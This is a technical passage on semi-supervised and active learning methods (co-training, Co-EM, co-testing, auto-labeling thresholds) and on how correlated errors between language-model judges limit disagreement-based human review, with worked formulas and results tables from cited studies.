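Co-training never takes a label back. Its classifiers are at their worst in the first rounds, and the wrong labels they assign then stay in the training set. Co-EM, which Nigam and Ghani introduced in 2000, uses probabilities instead of fixed labels. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between estimating missing labels and retraining on the estimates. Co-EM does this across two views:

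1. Train a classifier in the first view on the labeled examples.
2. Use it to estimate, for every unlabeled example, the probability of each category.
3. Train a classifier in the second view on those estimates.
4. Use the second classifier to estimate the probabilities again, and retrain the first one on them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times.

A page with a 70% probability of being a course page counts as 0.7 of a course page and 0.3 of a non-course page, and both numbers can change in the next round.

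Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2002), in *Active + Semi-Supervised Learning = Robust Multi-View Learning*, interleaved this procedure with co-testing and called the result Co-EMT. Each round runs Co-EM on the labeled and unlabeled examples to get one classifier per view. A person then labels a contention point, chosen as in co-testing, and the next round restarts Co-EM from the human labels, including the new one.

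Co-EM should make the classifiers more accurate, which improves the choice of queries. Those queries should then give Co-EM better labels than a random sample would.

### Tests with correlated and incompatible views

Muslea's thesis tests Co-EMT on 60 artificial text-classification tasks, four for each of 15 combinations of view correlation and incompatibility. The number of clumps in each category (one, two or four) determines how correlated the views are. Between 0% and 40% of the examples are incompatible, meaning that the correct rules for the two views give them different labels.

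Every method had 40 labels and 10,448 features. Co-testing and Co-EMT started with 10 random labels and made 30 queries, while the other methods received 40 random labels and 600 unlabeled examples. One of these other methods was ordinary EM, which pools the features and trains a single classifier on its own estimates.

Co-testing did worst in this comparison. With so few labels and so many features, choosing which examples to label helped less than using the unlabeled ones. But co-training and Co-EM were unreliable, since they beat EM when each category had one clump but lost to it when each had four.

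Co-EMT had the lowest average error rate at all 15 combinations. It beat co-testing by a statistically significant margin at all 15, co-training at 13, EM at 12 and Co-EM at 10. It barely beat Co-EM when the views were uncorrelated, and it barely beat EM when there were four clumps and at least 20% of examples were incompatible. Muslea expected EM to win if even more examples were incompatible.

Muslea's explanation is that active queries compensate for correlated views. In Co-EM, the labels one view provides help the other only within the same clump of similar examples. If the labeled course pages are all about artificial intelligence, the links to them can help the page classifier recognize more such pages, but they help little with theory courses. Querying a theory course page gives both views a labeled example to learn from in that clump.

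The results fit this explanation but don't show that the queries have to be contention points. The experiment compares Co-EM using queried labels with Co-EM using randomly chosen ones, so any sensible query rule might have produced a similar gain. Muslea expected other rules to help too. The one alternative tested in the thesis, EM combined with query by committee, barely improved on EM, but that test didn't use Co-EM.

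Muslea also ran the five methods on two real datasets, using text for both views of the advertisements. The table gives their error rates.

| Method | Course pages, 65 labels | Advertisements, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Co-EMT | 3.98% | 5.75% |
| Conservative co-testing | 4.80% | 7.70% |
| Co-EM | 5.08% | 7.80% |
| Co-training | 5.18% | 7.54% |
| EM | 5.32% | 8.55% |

Co-EMT made about a quarter fewer mistakes than co-testing on the advertisements. On the course pages, its lead over co-testing was not statistically significant.

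### A fast start or a better finish

The best method for the course pages depends on how many of them people can label. In Muslea's 2006 study, co-training and Co-EM came close to 95% accuracy with only 12 labeled pages and 933 unlabeled ones, but they were still at 95% with 180 labels. Co-testing needed about 40 labels to reach 95%, but it later reached 98%.

In Muslea's interpretation, semi-supervised methods get the most out of a handful of labels, while active learning aims for a perfect classifier. However, the 95% ceiling depended on the learner. All these methods used naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence. In *Co-EM Support Vector Learning*, Brefeld and Scheffer (2004) ran Co-EM with support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between the categories. The average error rate on the course pages was 0.99%, or about 99% accuracy,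 and Muslea acknowledges that this took only 12 labels.

Changing the learner alone was not enough. A support vector machine trained without unlabeled data misclassified 10.39% of pages, while co-training with support vector machines misclassified 4.45%. Neither study included co-testing with support vector machines, so the results don't show whether co-training or co-testing is better when both use them. They do show that semi-supervised learning can exceed 95% accuracy without any queries.

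Success also depends on how independent the views are. In another experiment, Brefeld and Scheffer started with independent views and copied features from one into the other with a probability of 90%, 99% or 99.9%. As the views became more alike, Co-EM lost accuracy faster than co-training did. At the higher copying probabilities, a support vector machine that ignored the unlabeled data beat every method that used it.

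### A threshold for machine labels

How confident should a classifier be before the learner accepts its label? Wang and Zhou answered this in their 2008 paper with a method they call Paradigm 2. Each classifier outputs a number between −1 and 1. The sign is the predicted label, and the size measures confidence. For each randomly drawn contention point, the learner does the following:

1. If the first classifier's output is larger in size than a threshold, accept its label.
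2. Otherwise, if the second classifier's output is larger than the threshold, accept that label.
3. Otherwise, ask a person.

The machine therefore labels some of the contention points too. For this to be safe, Wang and Zhou add an assumption that links the size of the outputs to the error rate. For any two classifiers f and g in the same view,

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ L₁ · d(f, g) · ‖x‖,

where d(f, g) is the probability that they predict different labels, L₁ is a constant and ‖x‖ is the length of the example's feature vector, which is at most L₂. If g is the correct classifier, d(f, g) is the error rate of f. An error rate of at most 1/(16L₁L₂) then keeps every output of f within 1/16 of the correct output.

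Wang and Zhou set the threshold at 1/16. If a classifier outputs 0.10, the correct output is between 0.0375 and 0.1625, so the positive label is right. The two classifiers can't both exceed the threshold on a contention point, because both would then be right even though they predict different labels.

This is a strong assumption. Halving all of a classifier's outputs changes none of its labels, so d is 0 between the original and halved versions, but their outputs differ. The inequality then fails, so the class can include only one of the two versions. More importantly, the assumption rules out the case that makes machine labels dangerous, an accurate classifier that is confidently wrong about a rare group of examples.

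Theorem 3 states that, with this assumption and alpha-expansion, Paradigm 2 reaches an error rate of ε with probability 1 − δ. People label the whole first batch, which contains

m₀ = (1/L) · (4V log(1/L) + 2 log(8(s + 1)/δ)) examples, where L = min(α/16, 1/(16L₁L₂)).

The later batches are as large as in plain co-testing, but people label only the contention points on which both classifiers fall short of the threshold. Wang and Zhou call the total number of human labels "much smaller" than in plain co-testing. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't limit how many contention points people label, and the first batch can be much larger than in plain co-testing. The table uses the earlier example with α = 1, a VC dimension of 10, a target of 0.1% and 95% confidence, for which plain co-testing needs about 24,000 labels.

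| L₁L₂ | First batch | Total labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 2,000 | 2,000 to 24,000 |
| π | 8,600 | 8,600 to 31,000 |
| 10 | 35,000 | 35,000 to 57,000 |

The middle row applies, for instance, to linear classifiers with weight vectors of length 1 when the examples are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. In the last row, Paradigm 2 needs more labels than plain co-testing even if the machine labels every later example.

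When the data lack the expansion property, Paradigm 2 uses the labels it has saved on examples where the views agree but neither is confident. This can uncover some of the errors the views share, but not confident ones.

Wang and Zhou ran their test on the course pages without the threshold. In each round, a person labeled one contention point and one agreed example, both chosen for low combined confidence. The learner labeled one of each itself, chosen for high combined confidence. With the same number of human labels, this method had a lower error rate than plain co-testing, and the gap grew with more labels. But plain co-testing picked its contention points at random and queried no agreed examples, so the improvement may have come from better queries rather than the learner's own labels.

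### Letting people correct the machine

A person can also check the machine's labels before they enter the training set. Pierce and Cardie (2001) proposed this in *Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets* and called it corrected co-training. They had found that co-training added too many wrong labels to the training set when the task was to mark noun phrases in text.

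Checking the learner's labels is most useful when a label takes long to write from scratch. *Corrected Co-training for Statistical Parsers* (Hwa, Osborne and colleagues, 2003) applied this approach to parsing, where each label is a tree showing how the phrases of a sentence fit together. The study used two different parsers, 1,000 labeled sentences and about 38,000 unlabeled ones. The corrections came from an existing collection of hand-parsed sentences.

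The researchers' own version, one-sided corrected co-training, has a person check only one parser's trees, while the other's go into the training set unchecked. When the researchers selected sentences using the parsers' true accuracy, this version matched full correction with about a third as many phrases to check. The advantage was smaller when they used the parsers' own probabilities, as a real project would have to. It disappeared when they corrected the other parser's output instead. One parser produced fewer trees when it had little training data, so there was less to correct.

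Corrected co-training can catch an error that both views make confidently, because a person sees confident labels whether or not the views disagree. But the selection rule can keep some of these errors from reaching the person. Hwa and colleagues chose sentences on which one parser scored its tree well above the other parser's tree. This rule would skip a sentence if both parsers gave the same wrong tree a high score.

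### When both views are confidently wrong

In co-testing, an error that both views make stays in the pool and does no further harm, but if the learner labels examples itself, that error becomes training data. Suppose 60 of 600 unlabeled pages are theory courses, and both views give each one a 90% probability of being some other kind of page. Co-EM then trains on the equivalent of 54 wrong labels and 6 right ones. A person who labels one of these pages correctly adds only one right label.

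Co-EMT restarts from the human labels after every query, so an early mistake need not persist. But if those labels include no theory courses, each restart can produce the same error in both views, and no query will reach it. Ten random starting labels have a 90% chance of missing a clump that makes up 1% of the pool.

Some current projects divide the work similarly, using language models instead of views. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes panels of models that label conversations using detailed definitions, while people write the definitions and resolve disagreements. The definitions reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57, and the models followed them more faithfully than human annotators did. People therefore have far fewer cases to examine. But if every model misapplies a definition in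 the same way, the wrong label enters the training data for other classifiers without human review.

Labels for randomly chosen examples can help limit such errors. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) presents a method that accepts an AI label when the model's uncertainty is below a threshold and sends the other examples to an expert. It uses a small set of expert labels to set the threshold so that, with high probability, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset stays below a chosen limit. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) points out that such guarantees require the errors in the expert-labeled sample to be representative of those elsewhere. Contention points can't serve as that sample because they leave out errors the views share.

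Even a valid guarantee covers only the total. With a limit of 1% on 10,000 pages, all 100 permitted errors could be theory courses.

Checking the machine's labels also takes human labels. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, found that even seemingly bad models can label a reasonable share of a dataset accurately, but that guaranteeing this accuracy can take a prohibitive amount of human-labeled data. For example, to be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the machine's labels are wrong, a person has to check 299 random ones without finding a mistake, and for a limit of 0.1%, 2,995. The number of labels to check grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error limit, so a project that needs this check loses the exponential saving even if the classifier needed only about log(1/ε) labels.

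## Which errors can disagreement never reveal?

Co-testing can reveal some shared errors because each new label may change the classifiers. But when two finished models check each other's outputs, as language models now often do, neither changes, so their shared errors stay hidden. The number of shared errors depends on how often each model is wrong and how strongly their errors are correlated.

### The shared-error rate

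Let E₁ equal 1 when the first classifier is wrong about an example and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ the same way for the second classifier. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. With two categories, the average of the product E₁E₂ is the shared-error rate s, because the product is 1 only when both classifiers are wrong.

The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or s − p₁p₂. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ. A variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so solving for s gives

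s = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply this formula to pairs of language models in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation.

Shared errors are among each classifier's own errors, so s can't exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂. The share of the better classifier's errors that disagreement exposes is therefore

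1 − s / min(p₁, p₂).

The table applies these formulas to classifiers with error rates of 10% and 5%. The disagreement rate is p₁ + p₂ − 2s.

| Error correlation | Shared errors | Disagreement | Better classifier's errors exposed | Disagreement divided by shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 14% | 90% | 28 |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 64% | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 8.8% | 38% | 2.8 |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 5% | 5% | 0% | 1 |

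In the last row, the worse classifier makes every mistake the better one makes and an equal number of others. A person who labels the disagreements finds the better classifier right every time, although it is wrong on one example in 20 overall.

The last column shows the largest α possible for this pair under alpha-expansion. If the two error rates are equal, the ratio can fall to zero.

With more than two categories, two classifiers can both be wrong and still disagree. The formula then gives the probability that both are wrong. The shared-error rate is that probability times the fraction of those cases in which both give the same wrong answer.

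### How often language models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer. They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). When both models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have produced matches 33% and 13% of the time.

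Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because many questions have one wrong answer that is more tempting than the rest. But disagreement can't reveal a shared error, whether it comes from shared training data or a trick question. Some pairs made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described the models as related.

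Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Better models make fewer mistakes, but comparing them with a second model may miss a larger share of those mistakes. The researchers also found that a model acting as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

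Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the answer key. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, tested three models on 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every answer the software could read was the same and contradicted the key. The researchers treat these questions as candidates for human review because either the models or the key could be wrong.

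### Does a different kind of model help?

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families reduces shared errors. They gave true and false claims from five datasets to 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and came from five families, including Llama and Qwen. The study covered 498 combinations of a dataset and a pair of models. It mainly measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept as true.

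The researchers read each model's verdict from the probability it gave to the answer "Yes" and, separately, from a probe, a simple classifier they trained on the model's internal activity. After they adjusted the "Yes" answers to be as frequent as the positive verdicts from one type of probe, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes.

The probes did better because they were more accurate. The first term of the formula, p₁p₂, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Even with probes, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the better reader's errors.

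Pairing different families lowered the error correlation but had little effect on false agreement.

| Probe | Pairing | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

The two types of probe separate true from false in different ways. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its members came from the same family.

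The formula explains why lowering the correlation between two models' errors can do little to reduce the errors they share. If each model is wrong on 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of these claims. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but if the replacement is wrong on 26% of these claims, the shared-error rate is still 9.8%.

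Something similar affected the comparison itself. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, which raised false agreement across families. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was the same within and across families, and with mass-mean probes it was about one point lower across families than within them.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test for AI judges. The models were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They answered without reasoning first, so the numbers may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

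If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors have that correlation, the formula gives shared errors on 4.8% of pairs and disagreement on 6.5%. Disagreement would therefore expose only about 40% of either judge's errors. The estimate is rough because an 8% error rate means only about 32 mistakes per judge, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.68.

The errors of frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were wrong about a third of the time. If an open-weight judge with a 34% error rate checks a frontier judge with an 8% error rate, the formula gives shared errors on 3.6% of pairs and disagreement on 35%. A person would have to review more than five times as many disagreements to find about a third more of the frontier judge's errors.

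Using models with different designs did not produce independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which only output probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On one decision model's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, and on the other's, 86.5% did. If the errors had been independent, about half of the verdicts would have repeated the mistake. The second decision model is a weaker test of whether a different design helps, because its developers built it by retraining a language model.

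### Larger panels

Adding judges gives more chances for one to dissent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model labeled whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, the majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

The average error correlation between judges was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a correlation into an effective number of independent votes:

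k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For k = 9, this gives 2.2. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

The panel's majority vote was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items, and the judges had split on about 250 of those. But they split on 681 items in all, so a person would have had to check about two thirds of the material to find these mistakes. Some of the errors are also debatable, because people disagreed about many of the sentences. Even among items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

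Correlations between pairs of judges don't determine how many errors a larger panel shares. Suppose three judges each make 100 mistakes on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each pair shares 20 mistakes. If every pair shares the same 20, all three judges are wrong on those questions. If each pair shares a separate set of 20, the third judge dissents on every shared mistake. The judges disagree on 240 questions in either case, so we can't tell from the number of disagreements whether all three are wrong together on 20 questions or none.

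Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, makes this point in general for three or more models and measures how much it matters. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model that used the correlations between all pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Models that are all wrong may still give different answers, so comparing their answers could flag some of those 17 problems.

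Multiple-choice tests can understate how often models fail together when they have to write their own answers. Chen gave the models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with a choice of answers and then without. At least one model chose the right option on each question, but on 10 questions every model wrote a wrong answer. Lucky guesses help explain the difference.

### Finding shared errors through contradictions

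Without labels, we can prove that some shared errors exist if the models contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with a complement, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they share an error, and we can count it without knowing which claim is false.

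The consistency floor is the share of complement pairs on which both models accept both claims. It can't exceed the false-agreement rate, because each such pair contains one false claim that both models accepted.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the consistency floor is 6%. In the other 4, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. These answers are consistent, so without labels the 4 pairs look just like pairs that the models got right.

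The floor captures more of the shared error for some models than for others. On four datasets, it accounted for 71–98% of false agreement between the models' "Yes" answers. Much of that came from models answering "Yes" to nearly everything, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 30–78%. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, it ranged from 5% to 77%. A model trained to be consistent rarely contradicts itself, so the floor can be close to zero even when false agreement is high.

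The method also needs pairs of claims that can't both be true. If both are true, accepting both is correct, but the method would count it as an error. Co-testing's classifiers give each page a single label, so they can't accept both "faculty page" and "not a faculty page". Their shared errors are therefore all consistent, and the floor would always be zero.

### Labeling agreed examples at random

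The direct way to find errors that the classifiers share is to label a random sample of the examples on which they agree. If the classifiers are wrong on a fraction r of these examples, a person who checks n of them at random finds no error with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. So if the person finds no error, we can be 95% confident that the classifiers are wrong on at most about 3/n of the examples on which they agree.

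Checking a small random sample of the examples on which the views agree is enough to rule out the worst cases. If two views have error rates of 10% and 5%, about 0.6% of the agreed examples are wrong when the errors are independent, and 5.3% are wrong when the errors overlap as much as possible. A hundred random checks would find no error 56% of the time in the first case but less than 1% of the time in the second. Showing that the rate is below 0.6% would take about 500 checks without an error.

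Medical researchers have met the same problem in discrepancy analysis, where they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one and retest only the patients for whom the results differ. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts usually advise against this method because it gives biased estimates. It counts every shared error as a correct result. If two tests had error rates of 10% and 5%, and the first test made all of the second's errors too, resolving every disagreement would make the error rates look like 5% and 0%.

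A random audit can find only errors that the reviewer recognizes, so a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the models will confirm it. The result may also not apply to another model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rate can depend on what it is judging, so an audit of its verdicts on one AI agent may be a poor guide to its verdicts on the next. The recommended protocol includes auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities.

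### Combining both kinds of label

A project that labels both contention points and agreed examples can use all the labels to estimate a classifier's error rate, but it can't simply take the fraction of labeled examples the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 contention points and 9,000 agreed examples, and a person labels a random sample from each group.

| Group | In the pool | Labeled | Classifier's mistakes found | Weight | Estimated mistakes in the pool |
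|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contention points | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Agreed examples | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 30 | 180 |

The classifier was wrong on 66 of the 500 labeled examples, or 13.2%. That is far too high an estimate for the whole pool, because contention points make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of the pool. Counting all the agreed examples as correct would give 3%, which is too low. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the pool gives an estimate of 480 mistakes in 10,000 examples, or 4.8%.

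Each weight is one divided by the probability that the person labels an example from that group. In general, if example i has a selection probability of πᵢ, and eᵢ is 1 when the classifier is wrong about it and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ eᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the labeled examples,

where N is the size of the pool. This is inverse-probability weighting. It is unbiased because an example enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then contributes eᵢ/πᵢ, so its average contribution is eᵢ. The method works only if every example has some chance of selection. If people label nothing but contention points, πᵢ is zero for every agreed example, and no weighting can recover the shared errors.

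The choice of sample can change the measured precision of automated labels, meaning the share of positive labels that are right. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that precision in one test condition was 67% on 81 hard cases but 96% on a representative sample of 24.

Weighting removes bias but can leave a lot of uncertainty. In the invented pool, each mistake found in a sample of 300 of the 9,000 agreed examples counts as 30. Finding 6 mistakes in the sample is consistent with a total of about 70 to 390.

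Among examples on which the views agree, labeling the more doubtful ones more often can reduce this uncertainty. Of the claims that both probes accepted in the study by Gorbett and colleagues, 23% of the least confident tenth were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. The weighted estimate remains unbiased as long as the more confident examples keep some chance of selection.

*Active Testing* (2021) introduced a similar approach for measuring a model's error with few labels. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a second language model to choose what to label. Examples on which the two models' predictions differ most are the most likely to come up, but others can too. Labeled examples leave the pool, so the weight for the m-th of M labels is slightly more complicated:

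v = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability of choosing that example at that step. If every remaining example is equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1.

In tests on four text-classification tasks, the typical error in the estimate was 32% lower than with the same number of randomly chosen labels. But the method did poorly for one model on a dataset of film reviews, which Berrada and colleagues traced to wrong labels. An example on which both models confidently agree is unlikely to be selected but gets a large weight if it is, so a single wrong label can distort the result. Giving every example a minimum chance of selection limits the size of the weights.

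## Should scarce human oversight of AI go where models disagree?

A person's judgment of an AI output can help train a better model, correct that output, or help estimate how often the system errs. Co-testing theory deals only with training, where a label is valuable because it changes the classifiers, whether or not anyone needed that particular page classified. A hospital that checks an AI-written discharge letter wants that letter to be right, while a regulator may want to know how many such letters are wrong. The best outputs to review depend on the purpose, and a good plan for correcting outputs can be nearly the opposite of a good plan for measuring errors.

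### Two models in place of two views

When two AI models take the place of the views, their disagreement on a question with exactly one right answer still means that at least one of them is wrong.

There is less reason to expect different mistakes from two language models than from two views. A web page and the links to it usually have different authors, but two language models usually receive the same prompt, and much of their training data overlaps. They are more like a committee whose members share one set of features than like two views.

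An organization that rents two finished models usually can't retrain them, so reviewing a disputed output corrects only that output. Even if it can retrain them, the promised exponential reduction in labels still depends on expansion, on retraining that does no harm, and on the kind of noise in the labels.

Finally, the theory assumes that any errors in the labels are random, but reviewers can also share a misconception with each other or with the models.

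### How well does disagreement predict an error?

A second model can signal disagreement without writing an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising one model's answer is to another. The first model, the generator, answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁ to y_T, where a token is a word or part of one. The second model, the verifier, processes the prompt and answer in a single pass and gives a probability p_v for each token of the answer. The cross-model perplexity is

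CMP = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p_v(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ), summed over t = 1 to T.

This is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 1.2. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10. In one example, a Llama model answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability. (The correct year is 1941.)

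The usual alternative is the entropy of the generator's own predictions, which is low whenever the generator is confident, even if it is wrong.

Gorbett and Jana compared the two scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one (0.5 is chance). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the generator's entropy, and it did better for 12 of 15 pairs of models. For one pair, cross-model perplexity averaged nine times as high when only the generator was wrong as in the other three outcomes, including the one where both models were wrong.

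The advantage was smaller on school mathematics problems, where the scores were 0.62 and 0.58. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the generator's entropy did slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75. With a supporting text, one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy scored 0.42, against 0.85 for the generator's entropy. For that pair, the verifier tended to assign lower probability to right answers than to wrong ones. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to gaps in knowledge that both models share.

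Having the verifier answer the question and comparing the two answers worked better than cross-model perplexity on all four tests. Among pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five points, the difference was negligible on MMLU (0.756 against 0.749) but large on the mathematics problems (0.90 against 0.62). The reason to use cross-model perplexity is therefore that a verifier needs much less compute to process a long answer than to write one. The experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. No verifier was less accurate than its generator, so the experiments don't show whether a weaker model can check a stronger one.

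### What disagreement finds and what confidence adds

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested disagreement between models as a reason to call in a person. In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and someone must later rule on what happened. Three language models from different developers ruled on 1,189 yes-or-no questions, using the same search results. The figures in the table are calculated from the accuracy Kota reports for the majority vote.

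| Votes | Average confidence | Questions | Majority wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 2–1 | any | 211 | 89 | 42% |
| Unanimous | below the median | 415 | 102 | 25% |
| Unanimous | above the median | 563 | 12 | 2% |

Split votes were the best single place to look for errors, since reviewing 100 of them would uncover about 42. But more than half of the majority vote's 203 errors (114) came from unanimous votes. A flawless reviewer who saw only the split votes would raise accuracy from 83% to 90%.

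Most of the unanimous errors came with lower confidence, so confidence can reveal errors that disagreement misses. Kota proposes accepting only the unanimous, high-confidence answers, which were 98% accurate, and sending the other 53% of the questions to people. Kota set the confidence cutoff on the same questions used to measure accuracy, and no people took part in the test.

Combining the models' votes added little by itself. The best voting rule was right 83.4% of the time, one point more than the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69.

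Some unanimous errors came from the search results that all three models shared. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host the television show *Saturday Night Live* that season. None of the ten sources mentioned Powell, and all three models wrongly answered no. A human reviewer with only those sources would probably have made the same mistake, so a reviewer needs a way to find other evidence.

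Kota also let the models see each other's reasoning and answer again, which gave a final accuracy of only 76%. Kota blames confident models for persuading others to abandon correct answers. The counts don't support this as the main cause, because almost as many answers changed from wrong to right (43) as from right to wrong (45). Agreement that came only after the exchange was a poor sign of accuracy, since the models were then right 57% of the time, little better than the 53% when they still disagreed. A team that uses disagreement to choose cases should therefore compare the answers the models gave before they saw each other's.

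### Escalating to a stronger judge

Other tests send uncertain cases to a stronger model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Jev, one of the two inexpensive decision models that Rao and Callison-Burch studied. Jev judged which of two responses was better, and cases where its confidence was below 0.9 went to GPT-6 Astra.

On 1,610 pairs of responses, Jev escalated 31.5% of the cases, which contained 85% of its errors. Jev and GPT-6 together were right 93.4% of the time, against 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. On the harder of the two benchmarks, Jev escalated 65% of cases, and the combination was less accurate than GPT-6 alone (92.2% against 93.0%). In a later test on two new sets of pairs, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but Jev escalated 74% of the pairs.

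Jev's confidence was less useful for telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones when the worse response was written more elaborately. The AUROC was 0.76 in that case, compared with 0.84 when both responses had the same style. On unsupported general prose, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev with other judges as the fallback, and found even smaller gains in accuracy. When inexpensive language models handled the uncertain cases, the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the confidence threshold chosen after seeing the right answers. Some of the confident verdicts that Jev kept were errors that the other judges would also have made.

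Escalation can raise accuracy above that of the fallback judge only if the first judge is sometimes right where the fallback is wrong. If the fallback is better across the board, escalation mainly saves money. That can still justify escalating to people, whose time costs far more than a model call. But these experiments replaced one model's verdict with another's, so they don't measure how many errors a person would correct.

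### When people disagree too

People may also disagree about the outputs on which models disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science studies, with 100 texts per task. They labeled the texts themselves, without discussing them, and had 13 language models label them under the same instructions.

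If p is the share of models that answer yes, the disagreement score is 2p(1 − p). It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. One dissenter among 13 gives a score of about 0.14, and two give about 0.26.

| Tasks | All three people agreed | The people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

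The models therefore disagreed about three times as much on texts that also divided people. This weakens the assumption that when models disagree, one of them must be wrong. A page is either a faculty page or not, but whether a speech uses "emotive rhetoric" may depend on the reader. If both readings are defensible, one person's label doesn't settle which model is wrong. When three people split 2–1, picking one at random gives the minority's answer a third of the time.

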